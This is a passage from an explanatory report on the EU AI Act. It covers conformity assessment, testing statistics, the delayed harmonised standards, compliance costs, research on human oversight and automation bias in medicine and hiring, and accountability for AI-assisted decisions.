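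A provider can follow the procedure carefully and still set a lax limit. If a firm writes down before the test that its program may reject up to 20 per cent of qualified nurses, gives reasons and then meets that limit, it has followed the procedure. An authority that wants to object must argue that the limit itself was wrong, so it needs its own view of how many qualified nurses a program may reject.

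### How much testing rare failures need

The CV program fails often enough for a few hundred cases to reveal the problem. Other failures are rare and much worse. For example, a system that sorts emergency calls might occasionally class a heart attack as a minor complaint, yet handle 300 test calls about heart attacks without a mistake. Its provider would still be uncertain how often it makes that error.

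Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each such call, independently of the others. The chance of *n* calls without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers look for the highest *p* that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time, so they solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

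Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The 300 clean calls show only that the system probably misses fewer than 1 heart attack in 100. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the provider needs about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials in all if one failure occurs. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in a million would take about 3 million clean trials, and hardly anyone can run that many with realistic cases. To claim fewer than 1 in 1,000 for men and women separately, the provider needs about 3,000 clean trials for each.

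The arithmetic also holds only if the test calls resemble the real ones. Three thousand recordings from Paris provide little evidence about callers in rural Flanders. An update to the model can change its behaviour, so the provider may have to start the count again. The rule also doesn't cover attackers, who search for an input that works instead of picking inputs at random. For cybersecurity, providers need people who deliberately try to break the system, and how much a clean result shows depends on their skill.

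Many AI systems can also produce different outputs from the same input on different runs, so two laboratories can test the same system and get different results without either making a mistake. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that reproducibility should mean stable measurements rather than identical outputs. The firm in Lyon could run its test twenty times and report that the program rejected between 14 and 16 per cent of qualified applicants in group B. If an inspector then found a rate of 15.5 per cent, that would confirm the result, while a rate of 25 per cent would be a reason to ask questions.

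### Who checks before the sale

Some conformity assessments require a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. In most Annex III areas, the provider carries out the assessment alone.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses outside biometrics, such as recruitment, exams and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
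| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law prescribes |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. Manufacturers can still assess some products themselves if they follow harmonised standards. A system that falls under both annexes follows the procedure for the product.

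The firm in Lyon therefore examines its own program. It checks that its quality management meets Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the program as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. It can do all this without any outsider seeing the table with the 6 and the 15 per cent, so a hospital cannot take the CE marking as evidence of independent approval.

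Self-assessment is cheap and fast, and the firm knows its program better than an outside assessor would. But the firm also wants to sell the program, so the reliability of self-assessment depends heavily on later inspections and on customers who ask to see the figures.

### Standards, and the missed deadlines

Harmonised standards are supposed to save each provider from having to devise its own way of proving that its system complies with the law. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. National standards bodies then vote on it. If the Commission finds that the standard fits the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

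From that moment, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this *presumption of conformity* shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. Providers may prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra work and uncertainty.

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. Its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August. The European Parliament records that they missed that deadline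 too.

They could not simply adopt an existing standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, to save time. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that the standard uses a different idea of risk and has a different overall aim. The Commission didn't explain the difference there, but a company usually manages risks to itself, such as lawsuits and lost customers, whereas the AI Act is about risks to people such as the nurse.

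CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which finally came out in July 2026. The presumption of conformity did not apply until the Official Journal published the standard's reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

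EN 18286 changes less for the CV program. The standard supports Article 17, so a firm that follows it can presume that its procedures comply with that article, but not that its data are representative or its program's accuracy appropriate. A company can have an excellent quality system and still sell a program that rejects 15 per cent of the qualified applicants in one group, provided it has recorded why it considers this acceptable.

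The standards on these matters are still unfinished. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation in July, and those on bias and data quality were due to follow in September. After consultation, the drafts still have to be revised, voted on and reviewed by the Commission. EN 18286 took about three months just to get from publication to the Official Journal, and by late October 2026 it was still the only one of the standards to have appeared there.

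If the other standards do not arrive in time, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which give the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might fill the gaps with guidance, which gives no such presumption. Makers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they apply standards that don't yet exist. Unless that changes before December 2027, they will all need a notified body to do the assessment.

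### Private bodies and public values

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, filed the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the AI standards and that the public can't find out which experts work for whom. If the standards set how much bias a recruitment program may have, unelected people are privately settling a question about a fundamental right.

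The European Commission answered that it checks every standard before publishing a reference to it, and that seven of its officials observe the committee's work. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard afterwards, and anyone can comment on the drafts during public consultation. Consumer groups and trade unions take part with EU funding. In a spring 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission added that industry has to take part too, because the work needs its technical knowledge.

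That last figure is hard to verify. According to the same reply, the Commission has no official statistics on participation, and the list of members omits their employers. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, which a charity usually can't afford.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and accepted that its review of the standards is meaningful (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct. The standards on bias and data aren't finished, so nobody can judge them yet.

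More openness would not remove the tension between two requirements in the checklist the Commission uses to review standards. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and it must also avoid interpreting the law. A standard that sets a chemical limit can do both. For the CV program, a standard that left no room for choice would have to set the largest permissible gap between groups, which would mean interpreting the right to equal treatment. A standard that avoids this will probably require providers to choose a limit and justify it. The firm in Lyon would then make the value judgement, with even less of a public mandate than a committee has. Sector profiles would at least move the decision to a place where others can see it and argue about it.

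### The objection from cost

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance could cost the provider another €3,000 to €7,500, and a deployer might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. By these estimates, the provider would pay roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value.

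Companies can object that an average is a poor guide to their own costs. Written procedures, a test set with reliable labels and 3,000 realistic trials cost much the same whether a firm sells its program to five hospitals or five hundred, so the cost per copy is highest for small providers. The missing standards add to the burden, because a firm that prepares early has to devise its own methods, perhaps with expensive consultants, and may have to start again if the standard turns out differently. Parliament and the member states accepted much of this. Recital 2, as reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected", and recital 40 cites the risk of significantly higher costs as a reason for the new dates. The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form of quality management that was previously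 reserved for the very smallest.

Digital-rights and consumer groups opposed the postponement, arguing that it leaves people unprotected while the systems are already in use and rewards companies that did nothing over those that had prepared. During the delay, the people a bad system misjudges still bear the harm, which companies do not count in their compliance budgets. In the example, the program rejects 60 of the 400 qualified applicants. If it treated group B as well as group A, it would reject 24, and the other 36 nurses would not lose a chance of a job.

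Both sides have a point, but about different duties. It is hard to demand that a small firm follow an unfinished cybersecurity standard. But the firm in Lyon could start counting wrong rejections separately for each group this month, because that requires no standard and Article 4a already lets it use the sensitive data it needs.

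## Human oversight

The firm in Lyon can legally sell a program that still makes mistakes, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Act relies on someone at the hospital in Ghent to catch some of those mistakes before a nurse loses her chance at an interview.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe.

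When a program ranks nurses' job applications, human oversight means that a recruiter checks the ranking and is able to recognise and change a bad one. If she clicks "confirm" on the shortlist without that ability, she isn't overseeing the program. If she reads every CV herself and never opens the program, she is making the decision alone. Oversight also differs from the review that a rejected nurse might request afterwards, because the recruiter should check the ranking whether or not anyone complains.

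Some kinds of oversight are harder for people than others. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder, because the person has to find the wrong outputs among the right ones. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding kind synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

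The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the online text of the amended Act. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
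- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The firm in Lyon could add a screen that shows which parts of a CV lowered a nurse's rank. It could also instruct the hospital to read a sample of the rejected applications, because a recruiter who sees only the shortlist never sees the qualified nurses the program wrongly left out. A stop button does little for a hiring program, and it may be useless for an AI agent that acts faster than anyone can follow.

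The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the hospital has reason to think that the program presents a risk even when staff use it correctly, it must suspend the program and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Otherwise the hospital may organise its staff as it likes. Neither article specifies how many rankings one recruiter may check in a day or what share of the errors she has to find.

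The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this is because a wrong match has significant consequences. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it deems two checks disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

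A second checker helps less when both people make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4. But the system picks out people who look alike, so both checkers will probably be wrong about many of the same faces, and the real figure is probably between 4 and 20.

### When an overseer helps

The argument for oversight is that fewer people will be harmed because a trained person will notice some of the system's errors, have the time and authority to act on them, and do so. This also depends on that person leaving correct outputs alone.

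In the firm's test, the program was right about 9,444 applicants and wrong about 556. Suppose a recruiter reviews all 10,000 results and corrects half of the errors, leaving 278. If she also overrules 2 per cent of the correct results, she adds 189 new errors, and the total falls from 556 to 467. If she overrules 5 per cent instead, she adds 472, and the total rises to 750.

In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. She reduces the number of errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*. In this example she must wrongly overrule fewer than about 2.9 per cent of the correct results. If the program made half as many errors, the limit would be 1.4 per cent. So as systems become more accurate, it gets easier for a conscientious overseer to make the results worse. (The formula counts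 all errors as equally bad, though a hospital might reasonably mind a lost nurse more than an unsuitable interview.)

There is some evidence that people using an AI system can do worse than the system alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who could not. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from it.

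### Do people notice the errors?

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants at the start that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90 per cent on the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and 0 per cent. On the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

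The physicians' own accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. They resisted the system to some extent, since following it on the last ten recordings would have made every answer wrong. But a physician who realised what was happening could have got all ten right by reversing the system's answers. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

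Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the system's. Designers of oversight often recommend this method, known as *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think first. On the last ten recordings, 52 per cent of this group's final answers were correct, compared with 65 per cent in the other group. Their first answers stayed about as accurate as before, so the decline came from physicians giving up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the system.

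A real system's performance would rarely collapse within 40 recordings, and a physician at the bedside can also examine the patient, which might make errors easier to catch. But a gradual decline on a busy ward may be harder to notice than a sudden one in a quiet room.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than in ordinary use, so the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

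Explanations may not protect people either. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the system's image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. This is a problem for Article 14, which refers to interpretation tools as a way of understanding the output.

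People who review one case at a time cannot detect some errors. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Staff had used it routinely without recognising how poorly it performed.

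The recruiter in Ghent has the same difficulty. The program wrongly rejects 15 per cent of qualified nurses in one group and 6 per cent in the other, but she can't see this difference in a single CV. Someone has to count the errors across many applicants. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish checking individual outputs in real time from *systemic oversight*, in which developers or managers examine many results together and can have the system retrained.

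### What people do with the advice

A person may be able to find an error and still accept it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

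Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was presumably larger than the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, although they did not have to.

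The physicians in the trial were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, which included practice in evaluating a model's output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show that training is useless.

Better warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, again with errors in three of the model's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers based the scores and traffic lights on ratings by three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small. It also depends on the other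 models not making the same mistakes as the first.

Hiring experiments are closer to the case in Ghent, and two of them seem to contradict each other. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview, in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. According to HCAMag's trade press report *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

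Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. When a simulated AI system recommended only candidates from one group, participants chose those candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. The recommendations sometimes influenced even people who thought them poor or unimportant.

Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations through reaction times, were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes this less precisely as a 13 per cent drop in bias.

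The professionals in the other experiment followed the advice much less. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. A "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" model used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree.

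The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the same countries to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, others used the fair version and others used the generic one. Participants knew which version they had and that the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

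The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) concludes that professionals choosing between applicants "largely ignored AI advice". Even when the model graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice. They gave the generic version of the model, which discriminated, as much weight as the fair version. The advice had little influence, but enough to change the outcome. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair version did not, and those who used the generic version favoured men and disadvantaged Italians.

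The studies' designs probably explain much of the contrast. Wilson and colleagues made the qualified candidates equal, so participants had no strong reason to reject a recommendation and could use it to break a tie. Gaudeul and colleagues gave experienced professionals applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had their own views about what counted. Hiring includes both kinds of choice. Human oversight won't correct bad recommendations if the overseer follows all of them, and she will overrule good ones as well as bad if she mostly follows her own preferences.

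### Time and authority

Participants in the Washington experiment had four minutes to read a job description, five CVs and the recommendations, which leaves less than 50 seconds per CV. A recruiter with 300 applications would need about four hours at that speed, or 25 hours if she spent five minutes on each. Thorough checking uses up the time that automation is supposed to save, so the employer always has a reason to keep the checks short.

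Overseers can also have formal authority that they are reluctant to use. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their answers are unsurprising, since a recruiter with the formal power to reject every ranking may still expect trouble if she uses it often.

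Article 26 of the EU AI Act could help, because it requires a hospital that uses an AI system to give the person overseeing it authority and support. A hospital that gave its recruiter an hour to approve 300 AI rankings of job applicants would struggle to show that it had supported her. But the article sets no minimum time or staffing level, so an inspector would have to argue each case on its facts.

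### A division of work that succeeded

The Swedish mammography trial compared the usual reading of each scan by two radiologists with a procedure in which an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, *The Lancet*, January 2026). There were 52,872 women in the standard group and 53,043 in the AI-supported group (*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, The ASCO Post).

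| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the new procedure was no worse. Nobody has yet measured its effect on deaths from breast cancer.

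Sánchez suggests that AI support works better here than in open-ended diagnosis because its output is easier to check. The system marks a particular spot on an image, and a radiologist can check it by looking. To check a diagnosis written in fluent prose, a physician has to redo nearly all the reasoning. The trial did not test this explanation, but the results fit it. By the same reasoning, the recruiter would probably find a specific statement, such as "no intensive-care experience found", easier to check than an overall score of 61.

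The trial did not test oversight directly, because it compared two complete procedures. No group of women had their scans assessed by the AI system alone, so we can't tell from the results how many of its errors the radiologists corrected. The researchers also didn't plant wrong advice to see whether the radiologists would catch it. If the system was very good, the results might have looked much the same even with radiologists who seldom disagreed with it.

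In a small experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers examined 60 scans with and without the support of such an AI system. For the cancers that the system missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they used the system. The readers seem to have been reassured when the system marked nothing.

Using AI for a long time may also weaken the skills people need when they take over from it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it. In the three months afterwards, they found such growths in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. This before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients.

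Errors that get past an overseer don't always injure anyone, so counting corrected errors is a poor way to measure injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that, in 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Of these recommendations, 67 reached the final records, so the clinicians kept out fewer than half. But in 118 consultations, some of which may be among those 115, the reviewers judged that an existing risk had been fully removed. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

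### Legitimacy and blame

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, without addressing whether it should use the algorithm at all.

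This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a policy whose only safeguard is oversight. Under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the other requirements, so the firm in Lyon can't leave its data unexamined because a recruiter will check the results. The danger is greater when the firm judges the remaining risk, because it might accept a 15 per cent rate of wrong rejections on the assumption that recruiters will find most of the nurses wrongly rejected. Given the experiments on hiring, it would need evidence for that assumption.

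Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the justification and evidence.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human overseer can be blamed for a failure she had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation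 they did not understand. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them so little practice.

The recruiter in Ghent could end up in the same position. If the program's ranking turns out to be discriminatory, the hospital can produce a record with her name on it and say that a trained person approved the shortlist. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Some overseers are careless, and a professional who approves what she has not read deserves some blame if she had the time, information and authority to do better. The hospital and the firm were responsible for providing all three.

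### Can the law make people less biased?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article requires the provider only to enable the overseer to remain aware of this bias, and awareness does not make her immune to it, as the trained physicians in Pakistan showed.

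Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the Act's explicit duty about automation bias should not fall on the provider, or at least not only on the provider. A confusing screen is the provider's fault, but people also rely too much on machines because of their workload, their motivation and the way their employer organises the job. The deployer controls much of this, yet the duty does not cover it.

Poor oversight is also hard to prove. Suppose an inspector finds that the recruiter agreed with the program in 95 per cent of cases. The program is right about 94.4 per cent of applicants, so a perfect overseer would agree with it almost as often. The inspector can't tell the recruiter from a perfect overseer without knowing which rankings were wrong, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions nobody can establish the correct answer.

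They suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on automation bias and how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias as a risk in its own right, instead of only requiring overseers to be aware of it. Regulating it as a risk would shift attention from the overseer's awareness of her bias to what happens when she uses the system, which can be measured.

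Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible definitions of success. Under the first, the person and the system together do better than the system alone. Under the second, they do no worse than the person alone. The hospital could test for both using some of the old applications that experienced nurses have already judged, so no applicant would lose an interview because of the test. It would record the errors made by the program alone, by recruiters alone, and by recruiters using the program, separately for each group of applicants.

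Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend testing users with incorrect advice as well, and tracking how often they accept it, how often they override the system and how long they take to verify its output. If the hospital planted 50 wrong rankings and its recruiters caught 40, the catch rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 per cent. If they caught only 10, the hospital could give them more time, ask the firm for a clearer screen, or stop using the ranking.

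People may be more alert during a test than during routine work, so the hospital would have to repeat the test without announcing which rankings it had planted. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends continuously monitoring the decisions people make with AI and giving those people data on their own performance. Sebin and Karaman Sebin caution that there is still little evidence that such governance procedures reduce harm to patients, and they present their own controls as safeguards that others should test.

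## Accountability, records and incident reports

The recruiter's name in a hospital's file shows who approved a shortlist, but nobody has to explain the decision unless someone has the right to ask for an explanation.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines *accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a bank refuses someone a loan, the bank is the actor, and the forum might be a financial supervisor, a court or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose any. But Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

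The definition has lasted. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on applications of large language models, also treat accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. They complain that writers on AI confuse it with neighbouring ideas. A bank that scores loan applications by computer could have any one of these without the other three:

- *Transparency.* The bank publishes its program's error rates, but nobody can make it explain them. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this "publication without consequence".
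- *Moral responsibility.* An engineer notices that the program misreads some applications and keeps quiet to avoid extra work. Nobody finds out, and the one applicant affected gets an equally cheap loan elsewhere. The engineer deserves blame but never has to answer to anyone.
- *Liability*, the legal duty to compensate for harm. A law makes the bank pay for certain losses even if it took every precaution, and its insurer settles a claim confidentially. Nobody did anything wrong, and nobody explains anything.
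- *Accountability.* A supervisor with the power to fine the bank questions it in private about a refusal. It concludes that the bank acted properly and that the applicant lost nothing.

### One refusal, many hands

Suppose a software firm in Milan starts selling a credit-scoring system in January 2028. Inside the system, another company's general-purpose language model reads applicants' bank statements. In March, an electrician in Antwerp asks her bank for €20,000, and the bank wrongly refuses. Four decisions led to the refusal:

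1. In February, the model's supplier released an update that mistook some repaid loans for open ones.
2. The firm in Milan had tested its system with the old version and did not repeat the tests. The electrician scored 570 points, although a correct reading would have given her 630.
3. The bank had set its pass mark at 600, while the firm recommended 560.
4. A clerk confirmed the refusal in under a minute without opening the statement, which showed that the electrician had repaid her old loan.

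She would probably have got the loan if any one of the four had acted differently, and each has an excuse. The supplier did not design its model for credit scoring. The firm did not know about the update. The bank is entitled to lend cautiously, and it had bought a product with a CE marking. The clerk had to handle 20 applications an hour.

When many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to work out who did what, and perhaps nobody contributed enough to deserve all the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996.

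Bovens distinguishes four ways for a forum to assign accountability within a large organisation. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member for the conduct of the whole, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers individual accountability morally the most adequate, but it requires the forum to know what each person did. The forum does not need to know this to hold the organisation itself to account.

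The AI Act mostly relies on organisations for accountability. Under Article 47, in Osborne Clarke's edition, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance when it draws up the declaration of conformity. The firm in Milan must therefore answer to the authorities for its system's accuracy, even though the misreading began with the supplier's update. Article 25 requires the firm and the supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the firm will get. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. A small firm may still struggle to negotiate useful terms with a supplier many times its size.

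### Could nobody be responsible?

Many hands make it difficult to divide responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be none to divide. One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. The argument has five steps:

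1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings. Its maker can't predict what it will do in each situation, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error.
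3. The operator often can't supervise it either, because the machine has more information, works too fast or would be too expensive to watch.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.
5. Society can't simply give up such machines, because simpler ones could not do the same work.

Matthias concludes that moral practice and the law must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap, or people will unjustly take the blame for things they couldn't control.

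The second step does not fit every AI system. The scoring system in Milan doesn't need to learn while banks are using it, and the electrician's refusal followed an update that a company chose to release and could have tested. Still, even a neural network that no longer changes can surprise its maker, who can't read what it has learned and has to infer it from tests.

A more general reply is that whoever chooses to use an unpredictable system must answer for that choice. The bank did not choose the misreading, but it had control over its decisions to let the system influence loan decisions, set the pass mark at 600 and give clerks three minutes per application. Matthias partly anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it does not properly advertise the dangers. But he calls this a different point and adds that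 there may have been no safe alternative.

Much therefore depends on the fifth step, which is more convincing for a rover on Mars than for a bank. Banks lent money long before they had language models, and this one could have given its clerks more time to check refusals. If cost is the only obstacle to supervision, someone has chosen to accept the errors in order to save money.

Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against a mistake by one of them. That is a fair point about blame for a single refusal, but statistics matter for accountability, because a supervisor can ask the bank why it considered a certain error rate good enough and how it looked for errors. Some of the gap remains, because if every company tests carefully and an unforeseeable error still occurs, there may be nobody to blame.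 Even then, the companies can be required to explain what they did, and the law can make one of them pay.

### The records the AI Act requires

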